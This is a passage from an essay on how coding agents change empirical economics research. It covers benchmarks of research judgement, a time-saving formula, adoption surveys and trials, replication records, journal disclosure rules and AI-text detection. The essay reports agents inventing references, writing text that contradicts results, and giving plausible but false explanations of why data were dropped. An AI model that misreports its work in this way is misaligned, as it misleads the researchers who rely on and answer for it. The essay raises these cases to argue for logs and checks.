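The experiment's definition of failure also favours human decisions. If the person refused to approve a flawed paper, the run did not count as a failure. That is reasonable for a system meant to stop bad papers, but a person who rejected everything would have a failure rate of zero. The experts also judged identification separately, and found it credible in 31% of the fully automated runs and 65% of the runs with fixed code and human decisions. So even with fixed code and human decisions, 35 of the 100 runs lacked credible identification, and at least 19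 of those did not count as failures.

A reader could spot many of the failures without an economist's judgement. Of the 72 failures in the automated version, 21 were mainly due to invented references or facts and 18 to text that contradicted the results, compared with 15 due to problems with identification. Newer models and the automated checks described earlier would probably prevent many of the first two kinds.

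The automated version did worst on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where 88% of runs failed, compared with 64% to 72% on the other datasets. This fits Zampa's finding that agents do better with familiar material, though each figure comes from only 25 runs. A researcher with limited time should probably spend more of it on projects with unusual data.

### Could a model learn this judgement?

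The best evidence that models can learn research judgement comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. At least two of 24 recruited experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt was the standard for comparison.

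Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

The best experts measured how much a result varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the experts' solutions did either.

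These skills should carry over to economic problems with a score, such as finding a better way to combine growth forecasts. They carry over much less to identification. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, although this could be chance with so few problems. That test still had a score, whereas a causal study normally has none. TasteVal also does not test the choice of question, because the problems are supplied.

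Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a skill closer to choosing a question. They showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, and most other models were near the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

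That 77% applies only to clear cases. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs with strong confidence and a large difference in scores. The test shares economics' main difficulty, since there is no answer key for which proposal is better. But it measures agreement with experts in another field, so it doesn't show that models would judge economic questions badly or that the experts are right.

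Two other tests found weaknesses in how models choose what to pursue. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents proposed five small experiments and ranked them, but there was no evidence that their top-ranked experiment was better than the one they had written down first. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches, although this test penalises good ideas that nobody else had.

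Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) make the strongest case that models can learn judgement in the social sciences, in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They trained small models on thousands of short research pitches, each labelled with the tier of the journal that published the paper, then had the models sort new pitches into four tiers. In management, the best model was right 59% of the time, compared with 42% for a majority vote of journal editors and board members and 31% for leading general models. The method also worked in economics and six other fields, though they compared it with human judges only in management. Training for all eight fields took about $80 in fees and 72 hours on a powerful chip.

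A model can learn to predict which questions get into higher-tier journals, and may do it better than the journals' editors. That would help an economist who has 50 ideas and time for two. But journal tier is a stand-in for importance, and a model trained on it will learn a field's fashions along with its standards. The pitches also left out the methods and came only from published papers, so the test doesn't show whether a model can tell a credible comparison from a bad one.

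Identification may be partly testable, because randomised trials have sometimes measured effects that economists had also estimated from observational data. A benchmark could score models and economists on whether they can tell, from the observational study alone, if its estimate came close to the trial's. Economists might do worse than they expect. The benchmark would work for subjects such as job training, where governments have run trials, but not for a state's minimum wage, which no one has assigned at random.

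## How much research labour agents can take over

An agent can attempt nearly every implementation task in an empirical paper, but we can't infer from this how many hours it saves or how much it adds to the paper's value. Suppose an agent can do 18 of the 20 tasks in a project, and the other two are choosing the question and defending the identification. If those two take 40% of the hours, the agent can save at most 60%. If they also determine whether anyone reads the paper, they may account for most of its value.

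Data on AI use show similar gaps. Goldsmith-Pinkham cites a national survey in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI for work, but only about 5% of work hours involved it. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions in Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code, while Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it. Generating ideas and hypotheses made up only 4.2% and 2.1%, respectively. Yet Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the scientists Anthropic interviewed considered it the most important activity for new discoveries.

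### A formula for the time saved

Let s be the share of a project's hours that the researcher hands over, k the number of times faster the agent works, and v the hours of checking for each hour the work used to take. The new total, as a share of the old one, is

time = (1 − s) + s × (1/k + v)

Suppose a project used to take 1,000 hours, with s = 0.6, k = 10 and v = 0.2. People still spend 400 hours on the rest of the project, the agent works for 60 hours, and checking takes 120. The total is 580 hours, a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even if the agent worked instantly and nobody checked its work, the 400 hours would remain, and the speed-up would be only 2.5-fold.

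| | s | k | v | Time needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 10 | 0.2 | 58% | 1.7 |
| Agent ten times faster | 0.6 | 100 | 0.2 | 53% | 1.9 |
| Half the checking | 0.6 | 10 | 0.1 | 52% | 1.9 |
| More work handed over | 0.8 | 10 | 0.2 | 44% | 2.3 |
| Very slow checking | 0.6 | 10 | 0.9 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Instant, unchecked work | 0.6 | – | 0 | 40% | 2.5 |

Halving the checking time saves slightly more time than making the agent ten times faster. Anything that makes the agent's work easier to check, such as a short script or a good change log, can therefore save about as much time as a much faster model.

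Skipping the checks would reduce the total to 460 hours, but uncaught errors take time to fix later. By the earlier rough calculation, 46% of projects with 20 coding tasks would contain an error. If the checks would catch all of these errors, skipping the checks saves time only if fixing an error later takes less than about 260 hours on average (120/0.46). Correcting a published paper may well take longer, and it also damages the author's reputation somewhat.

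The formula adds up hours of work, which can fall much less than calendar time. Wallsten's study of broadband subsidies took two weeks instead of the year it would once have taken with an assistant, making it 26 times faster. If hours of work had fallen by the same factor, the agent would have had to take over more than 96% of them. But a year with an assistant includes many weeks in which one person waits for the other. An agent replies within minutes or hours, and the researcher can do something else in the meantime.

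Both k and v are hard to measure. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with software developers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. In the first, with tools from early 2025, experienced developers took 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In the second, which began in August 2025, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would underestimate the benefit. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

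Some evidence suggests that checking takes longer on harder tasks. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from academic scientists, mostly in the natural sciences and engineering. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task required more expertise. These figures leave out any checking they did outside the chat. For an economist, v is probably higher for a structural model than for a table of averages.

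### How large the share of hours could be

The value of 0.6 for s is an assumption. Measuring it would require data on how economists divide their time between tasks, and the closest available estimates cover science as a whole. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's study, reports that AI could take over between 27% and 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38%. At the median, research would speed up by a factor of only 1.6, even if AI did its share instantly and nobody checked it. Better figures for social scientists may come from Lyttelton and Wilmers at MIT, who asked participants in a study of coding agents about their time use.

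Anthropic also modelled how much more research the same budget could produce if everyone adopted today's AI. According to Radar Digital, it estimated that output would be 2.02 times as high in statistics, 1.96 times in computing and 1.41 times in chemistry. In the formula above, a twofold speed-up means AI takes over half of the hours, instantly and with no checking. If v were 0.2, taking over the same half would give a speed-up of 1.7.

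In a more extreme scenario, AI carries out every stage of research that does not require physical work. The model's estimate then rises to 15 or 16 times current output in the most computational fields, but only three to four times in laboratory sciences, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks. An economist who uses public data is closer to a statistician, while one who runs surveys in villages faces some of the same physical constraints as a chemist. This scenario is a poor guide to what economists gain by delegating only implementation, because AI would also choose the question and defend the identification.

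Scientists report smaller gains. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of this time back into research. Someone who works 40 hours a week would get through what used to take 47, a speed-up of about 1.2. This is an average over all sciences and all kinds of AI use, so an economist who delegates a whole data pipeline could save much more. The scientists also estimated the savings themselves, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without AI. Most of the study's authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI.

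### Why faster implementation may not mean more papers

The formula gives the time needed for one paper. How many papers an economist writes also depends on which tasks hold up the rest. Charles Jones and other economists who study growth call such tasks bottlenecks or weak links. In the simplest version, no task can substitute for another:

papers per year = the smaller of (projects implemented, projects judged)

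Suppose an economist can implement two projects a year and has the time and ideas to judge four. An agent that raises implementation to ten projects a year doubles output, from two papers to four. A better agent adds nothing more until the economist can judge more projects.

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that judgement could become more valuable as AI makes prediction cheaper, because people will have more decisions that require judgement. They define judgement as working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be. If a forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, someone still has to decide whether getting wet is worse than carrying an umbrella. Similarly, an agent can report how an estimate changes when Pennsylvania's border counties are the comparison group, but an economist has to decide whether that comparison is fairer.

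This also makes it hard to say what share of a paper's value an agent supplies. In Gans and Goldfarb's 2026 model, the quality of a product is the quality of its tasks multiplied together. Suppose a paper scores 0.8 for implementation and 0.5 for identification, so its value is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. An agent that makes the implementation perfect raises the value to 0.50. If the economist uses the saved time to find a better comparison group and raises identification to 0.7, the value becomes 0.70. Two-thirds of the gain then comes from the economist's work on identification, but the economist had time for that work only because of the agent.

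The economist Arin Dube similarly thinks that language models replace some of the work of research assistants, but that good ideas have always been the main constraint in economics. His view comes from *Arin Dube Thread*, a summary of his posts from when capable agents were only about three months old.

The best evidence for a bottleneck comes from software companies, whose records cover both the code people write and the work they finish. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from about 700 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents increased the lines of code added by 30% and the number of code changes submitted for review by 23%. But the number of finished tasks and projects did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers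 sent back a larger share of the changes.

Like Card and Krueger, Chen and Stratton rely on parallel trends, so their comparison would understate the benefit if, for instance, firms adopted agents when they expected a difficult year. Research also differs from software in that an author can post a paper without a colleague's approval. But an economist who cares about the results still has to review them, and a co-author or referee may have to review them again.

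Scientists in other fields describe similar delays. Those surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent verifying AI output. They also reported a shift towards safer questions. A tool that makes conventional projects easy may draw people away from more original ones.

### What social scientists do with coding agents

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists conducted in February and March 2026. It found that 81% had tried using AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was highest among economists, at 39%, followed by political scientists at 25%, and was 6% or less in public health, education and communication. Researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use agents as those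 with typically female names. Use was 40% higher at top universities than elsewhere.

These figures are rough estimates of adoption among all social scientists. Participants signed up for a study that offered free access to Claude, so they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. But the survey counted only command-line agents, so it missed people who use agents through a desktop app. The study is an MIT project with funding from the Gates Foundation and Anthropic. Anthropic also donated the subscriptions and published the results, and it has a commercial interest in what they show.

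In the six months before the survey, agent users posted about 75% more working papers than other researchers in the same field and at the same career stage, or about half a paper more per person. They also started about 10% more empirical projects, but there was no evidence that they submitted more papers to journals. These differences don't show that agents caused the increase, because people who write a lot of papers may also be the first to try new tools.

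A randomised trial can separate the two explanations, and the one linked to this survey reported its results in December 2026. Anthropic describes how the researchers recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. They then followed both these researchers and a control group for six months:

| | Users compared with non-users (survey) | Free access compared with no free access (trial) |
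|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | About 10% more | 14% more |
| Working papers posted | About 75% more | No increase |
| Papers submitted to journals | No increase | No increase |

The trial suggests that much of the 75% gap reflects who chose to adopt agents. But six months is short in economics, where papers often take years, so projects that started because of the trial may still become papers. They may also pile up at a later stage, as code did at the software firms. A longer follow-up could show which happens.

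The trial also tested free access to an agent, which is a weaker intervention than delegating implementation to one. In the group with access, 34% used AI for data cleaning, compared with 25% of the control group. For robustness checks, the figures were 39% and 28%. Because most people with access did not use AI for these tasks and some of the control group did, the effect on someone who hands over most of their cleaning and coding is probably larger than the averages suggest. But Anthropic had reason to hope for more papers, which makes its report of no increase easier to trust.

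Researchers expect more than the trial found. In the survey, 88% gave a score above 5 out of 10 when asked whether AI makes social scientists more productive at writing publishable papers. But 70% were less optimistic that AI would improve their field. Both beliefs can be right if agents help economists write more papers but readers and referees have no more time to read them.

### Research assistants in the acknowledgments

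If agents were replacing research assistants, fewer papers would probably thank an assistant. Wallsten had language models read the acknowledgments of all 11,718 working papers that the NBER issued from 2018 to October 2026. The models found thanks to a research assistant in 40% of the papers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and in 37% of the later ones.

Part of this small decline may be unrelated to AI. The share was highest in 2021 and 2022, possibly because economists wrote papers with more help during the pandemic. Compared with 2018 and 2019 alone, the decline is only 2 to 2.5 percentage points, which is borderline significant (p = 0.08 to 0.04). The evidence is stronger for individual authors. Economists who published in both periods thanked assistants 3 to 5 points less often after ChatGPT than before.

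The decline does not match the pattern of disclosed AI use. Asset pricing had the clearest fall among the large programmes, with a share 10 percentage points lower in 2025 and 2026 than in 2018 to 2024, but no authors disclosed using AI in its 2026 papers. This is weak evidence against AI as the cause, because few authors disclose what they use. Only about one NBER paper in 20 mentions AI, although 39% of the economists in the 2026 survey used a coding agent every week.

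One small series did change sharply. The NBER's Technical Working Papers are mostly about econometric methods, and between 29% and 52% of them thanked an assistant each year until 2025. In 2026, only 2 of 28 did, while 8 disclosed AI use. If each paper had a 40% chance of thanking an assistant, two or fewer of the 28 would do so about once in 9,000 times. Wallsten found this series only after looking at every programme, which makes a chance result more likely, but chance alone is still a poor explanation.

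The economists who wrote those 28 papers still thanked a research assistant in 39% of the 18 other papers they published at the NBER in 2026, compared with 48% of their earlier papers. Perhaps they now use AI for simulations and code in methods papers and still hire people for other projects. Methods papers rarely need anyone to phone restaurants or request records from a state agency.

Acknowledgments would be slow to show a change even if many economists had already stopped hiring research assistants. A paper published in 2026 may use data that an assistant cleaned in 2023, when chatbots could help with code but agents could not yet do a long task alone. Economists also need time to learn how to instruct an agent and check its work. Wallsten compares this with earlier kinds of computers, which took years to change how companies worked because people first had to reorganise around them.

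Acknowledgments also reflect customs about whom to thank. An author may thank someone for a single afternoon's help or forget someone who worked for months. Acknowledgments also don't measure hours. A professor who cuts an assistant's work from 20 hours a week to 5 will probably still thank them, so the share of papers that thank assistants could stay at 37% while assistants' hours fell by three-quarters. The number of assistants named in those papers hasn't changed, but that number has the same weakness. University payroll records would be a much better measure, because they show how many assistants work there and for how long.

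### How junior researchers learn to judge

Cleaning data is tedious, but it teaches people what can go wrong. A research assistant who discovers that an interviewer called 11 restaurants twice will probably look for duplicates in every later project. If agents take over this work, the next generation of economists may be worse at checking it, which would raise v in the formula.

The researchers with the most left to learn use coding agents most often. In the Anthropic survey, just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them at least weekly, more than twice the rate among tenured professors.

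A randomised trial by Anthropic suggests that the worry is justified. The company asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to write two small features with a Python library they had never used. Some could use an AI assistant capable of writing all the code, and the others worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz on the concepts they had just used. The group with AI finished the features about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance, but averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to catch an agent's silent failures.

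Scores varied a lot with how people used the assistant:

| Use of AI | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% |

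The people who asked about concepts made many errors and fixed them on their own, yet they were faster than everyone except those who delegated everything. But these groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so more curious or experienced people may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway. The quiz also came right after the task, so the trial does not show whether the difference lasts. An agent might leave people with even less understanding than the chat assistant used in the trial, since they can skip the code altogether.

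Supervisors can let assistants use agents and still train them. An assistant could write the cleaning rules for a small sample by hand, have the agent clean the full data, and explain every difference between the two results. A supervisor could also plant errors in a project for the assistant to find, which is also a good way to test an automated verifier. Both exercises teach the assistant to doubt a table that looks fine. Neither shows whether they can choose a good comparison group, so they also need to take part in discussions about the research design, which many assistants never did before agents.

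Professors used to spend time training assistants because they needed them to get clean data. Suppose an assistant works 10 hours a week at $20 an hour, or about $870 a month, while an agent costs $100 a month. A professor who only wants the data will choose the agent. Most of the benefit of training goes to the assistant and later employers, so professors who decide individually will train too few people.

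Departments could pay for the training directly, as they already do for doctoral courses. Deciding what to teach is harder. *ECO 7377*, a course note for doctoral students in economics, points out that a doctorate is a long and expensive investment whose best use depends on how research will work. A student who starts in 2026 will look for a job around 2032. Learning to check data and question an identification argument seems safer than learning Stata commands, but students may have to write a fair amount of Stata, or at least read it closely, to become good at checking.

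## Records, disclosure and responsibility

Nobody can check AI-assisted work unless its authors keep the right files. Ferrara offers a good test for a replication package. Someone with no access to the AI company should be able to reproduce every number in the paper from the archived files alone.

If an agent wrote code, the scripts saved in the replication package must run from the raw data to the final tables without calling a model. If a model produced data, such as labels for 100,000 news articles, the package needs to include the labels, because rerunning the labeling script may produce different ones.

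| What to keep | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Final scripts, software versions and a master script that runs everything in order | Whether the code gives the published numbers |
| Raw model outputs | How the answers became variables |
| Full prompts, codebook and instruction files | What the researchers asked for |
| Exact model version, settings and dates of use | Which model gave the answers |
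| Human labels, and who made them | How often the model was wrong |
| Change log | Which values the cleaning altered, and why |
| Analysis plan, people's decisions and session logs | Who made each choice, and how many specifications they tried |

Lars Vilhuber, the data editor of the American Economic Association (AEA), reports that only about 31% of replication packages in top economics journals have a master script. An agent can write one in minutes and test it in an empty folder. The test also exposes steps that no script contains, such as the one-off commands that Goldsmith-Pinkham's agent used to download files.

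When the data are confidential or a rerun is expensive, a log may be the only evidence that the code worked. In *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World*, Vilhuber suggests storing a cryptographic hash of each log, a short code computed from the log that no longer matches if anyone edits it. A matching hash proves only that the log hasn't changed since the hash was computed, so it helps to compute the hash right after the run.

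Being able to repeat the conversation with the agent matters much less than being able to rerun the code. Suppose an agent wrote the script that treats the four temporarily closed restaurants in the New Jersey survey as missing. Anyone could still run that script in 2036. A 2036 model given the same prompt might write a script that counts them as zero, but that script would not show where the published estimate came from. The original conversation is still worth saving because it can show specifications that the researcher or the agent abandoned, which the final code leaves out.

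### Why a hosted model may answer differently later

A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and its answers can change even if the prompt does not. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness In Large Language Models*, list four causes:

- **Sampling.** The model normally picks each word partly at random. Setting its "temperature" to zero makes it pick the most probable word, but some newer models do not offer this setting.
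- **Rounding.** Computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can matter. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Ferrara explains that the order can depend on which other users' requests the server is processing at the time. If "good news" and "neutral" are almost tied, a tiny difference can flip the label.
- **Routing.** Some models use only a few of their component networks for each word, and the selection can vary.
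- **Updates.** The provider may change the model without changing its name.

Providers also retire models. A dated version name, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, protects against silent updates but not retirement. An open-weight model avoids both problems because the researcher can store it, though its answers may still differ slightly on another computer.

Coqueret and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a model's outputs as draws from a distribution. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) proposes a compatible standard, under which a replication succeeds if its results fall within a margin set in advance, for example two standard deviations. If a model's accuracy over ten runs averages 92% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a rerun would succeed with an accuracy between 91% and 93%. This standard tests whether the method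 is stable, but reproducing the exact coefficient in the paper requires the saved labels.

### What economics journals require

*AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reviews the AI policies of the top 50 journals on RePEc, an online index of economics research. Twelve had their own guidance, 34 had only their publisher's policy, and 4 had no public requirement that Goldsmith-Pinkham could find. Authors can easily miss a publisher's rule. Wiley requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit to its journals, but he found no mention of this in the submission process at *Econometrica*, a Wiley journal.

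The rules also differ in what they cover. The American Economic Review's *Editorial Policy* and the Journal of Economic Perspectives, both AEA journals, have the same clause for authors. In political science, Reiter and Berinsky (2026), in *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, set out a broader rule for the *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS):

| Journal | Use that authors must disclose | Where |
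|---|---|---|
| AEA journals | AI used "in the preparation of the manuscript", including editing | To the journal, during submission |
| *Journal of Labor Economics* | Language models used to "write and substantially rewrite" the manuscript | Acknowledgment footnote |
| *Journal of Econometrics* | AI tools used in preparing the manuscript, and the reason | Published statement before the references |
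| AJPS | AI used in the manuscript or in the research behind it | Text or footnotes, and the submission questionnaire |

An economist whose agent cleaned the data and ran every regression, but who wrote the text alone, would have nothing to report under the *Journal of Labor Economics*'s wording. The AEA's phrase "preparation of the manuscript" may or may not cover such work. Only the AJPS policy clearly covers implementation work. The AEA's clause also does not require the description to appear in the published article. Its stated purpose is to help the journals understand how authors use AI, so readers may never see the description.

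Reviewers for the *American Economic Review* also have to disclose AI use, and they may use only tools that are guaranteed not to train models on the manuscript.

The data editors' rules are stricter about files but do not mention AI. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, last revised in February 2026, requires every program that turns raw data into analysis data, whether a person or an agent wrote it and even when the raw data are confidential. Authors may leave out analysis data only if others can fully reproduce them or if the data cannot be made public. Labels from a hosted model generally cannot be fully reproduced, so the policy already seems to require them. It does not explicitly require prompts, model versions or raw outputs. That may change, since Vilhuber co-wrote the paper by Coqueret and colleagues, which proposes a reporting standard for all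 three.

For working papers, disclosure is mostly voluntary. Students can face more detailed rules than professors. Princeton's Department of Economics' *GenAI Policy for Independent Work* (2026) has students list the tool, the task and how they checked the output, with a separate row for data and coding. In one example, a student ran AI-written code on a small subset of the data and verified the result by hand. Such rules are still rare for doctoral research. *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) found AI writing in 29% of the science and engineering dissertations filed in the US in 2026, while fewer than 5% disclosed any AI use.

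### Detecting AI writing

Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, used a commercial detector called Pangram to estimate how many economics working papers contained AI writing in summer 2026. Pangram flagged at least one 300-word passage as AI-written in almost half of the economics papers on arXiv and in roughly a quarter of NBER working papers.

A detector is a program trained on examples of human and AI text to tell them apart. It can flag human writing by mistake, and if one flagged passage is enough to flag a paper, longer papers are more likely to be wrongly flagged. A 12,000-word paper has 40 passages of 300 words. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of human passages, independently of one another, it would flag 1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18% of such papers written entirely by people. The actual rate must be far lower, because the detector Pangram flagged almost no papers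 from 2022. This method also counts a paper with one AI-edited paragraph the same as one that a model wrote from start to finish.

A detector also checks only the prose, so it can't show whether AI wrote the code. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, compared a different detector's results with authors' statements in 24 working-paper series. About one in seven papers that disclosed AI use had text that the detector flagged, and about one in eight flagged papers disclosed AI use. One reason for the small overlap is that about four in five disclosures mention work such as coding, data preparation or analysis, which leaves no trace in an introduction.

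Disclosures are also an incomplete measure of AI use. By the second half of 2026, about one in five papers in Fourie's series disclosed AI use, compared with about one in twenty at the NBER by Wallsten's count. Papers that disclosed AI use also named 0.55 more research assistants than other papers by the same economist. Fourie thinks AI may lead researchers to take on larger projects that need more help, but teams that write detailed acknowledgments may also be more likely to mention both AI use and research assistants.

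### The load on journals

More AI writing has not brought an equal rise in submissions. In June 2026, Goldsmith-Pinkham found little sign of a boom in the number of economics papers, using data from arXiv, the NBER, SSRN and submissions to the AEA's journals. By late September, the number of working papers was growing substantially, though unevenly across outlets. He found "a less dramatic story" in data from economics and finance conferences and from journal editors.

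The fear that agents will cause a flood of submissions comes partly from other fields. ICLR, a large AI conference, received about 20,000 submissions in 2026, and annual growth in submissions has reached 60%. But submissions were growing fast before coding agents existed, and economists may not have as many new questions to study as AI researchers do.

The management journal *Organization Science* may be a better warning. Its submissions have risen 42% since ChatGPT's release, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026). In the World Bank's *Weekly links July 31*, the economist David McKenzie reports that about a quarter of submissions now seem mostly AI-written, and that these tend to be weaker and more likely to be rejected without review. More reviewers also use AI, and their reports focus more on theory and less on data.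 This is unfortunate if agents are doing more of the data work, because reviewers most need to check that work.

### Does disclosure inform readers or punish honesty?

Goldsmith-Pinkham asks what decision disclosure is supposed to help someone make, though he doesn't oppose it. Disclosure could help readers reproduce the work, warn them about possible errors, or remind authors that they are responsible. Each purpose requires different information. For example, the medical journal *JAMA* asks for version numbers and dates of use, which help readers reproduce the work but not judge whether anyone checked the output.

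A bare statement that the authors used AI serves none of these purposes well. An editor quoted in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) says it gives editors little basis for interpreting the disclosure. Disclosing AI use may also harm the authors. Barbaro Simovski (2026), in *Nearly Everyone in Academia is Using AI*, argues that academics who moralise about AI give its users a reason to hide that they use it. But *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes the findings on how disclosure affects readers' trust as mixed. It also shows that computer scientists' disclosure statements don't match what their colleagues expect.

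Voluntary disclosure also makes it hard to interpret a paper that doesn't mention AI. Suppose that 50 of 100 teams used AI for their papers and 20 of them disclosed it. Of the 80 papers without a disclosure, 30 (38%) also involved AI. A reader who trusts those 80 papers more would penalise the 20 teams that were honest and favour 30 that used AI without disclosing it.

Journals could reduce this problem by requiring a statement from every author, including those who used no AI, and asking about tasks and checks. Some economists already provide part of this. Fourie's acknowledgments state that Gemini drafted the text, Claude edited it, and GPT-6 Astra helped with the code. Wallsten's state that Claude carried out the study under his direction and ChatGPT ran an independent replication. For the New Jersey study, a useful statement might be:

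> Claude Code wrote the cleaning and estimation scripts from our written rules. We read every line that drops, merges or recodes data. Codex re-estimated the main regression from the raw survey and got the same coefficient. Nobody read the code for the figures.

The last sentence is the one authors will be most tempted to leave out, but it tells a reader where to look first.

### Answering for code that nobody read

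The AEA's journals do not allow AI to be listed as an author. They hold authors "solely accountable" for AI outputs and require them to "thoroughly fact-check" those outputs, but the clause does not specify whether authors must read the code. The American Journal of Political Science's *AJPS AI Policy* requires authors to verify their analyses as well as their claims and citations.

Professors have long put their names on papers that rely on code that a research assistant wrote and that they never read. But they could ask the assistant why 40 restaurants were missing from the data, and the assistant had a reputation to protect. An agent asked in a new session may give a plausible reason that isn't why the restaurants were dropped, so researchers have to look for the answer in the change log and the record of decisions.

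Taking responsibility for a paper can mean accepting blame for its errors, which requires only a signature, or being able to explain the work. Goldsmith-Pinkham cites interviews about ten submissions that ICLR had rejected without review. Only one group of authors answered all the questions, and the others struggled or never completed the interview. These papers were not typical, and he suspects that economists' habit of defending their work in seminars makes such cases less likely. But seminar audiences usually ask about identification and seldom about the code that merges the data.

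The journal's own checks don't fill this gap. The AEA's data editor runs reproducibility checks before final acceptance, but wrong code can pass them.

A reasonable minimum is that authors can explain every research decision and, for any code they haven't read, name a check that would probably have caught a serious error. This could be the row counts and list of unmatched counties for a merge, or an independent rewrite for the main regression. If they can't name a check, they should read the code. Papers with several authors should also record who did each check, since each may otherwise assume a co-author did it.
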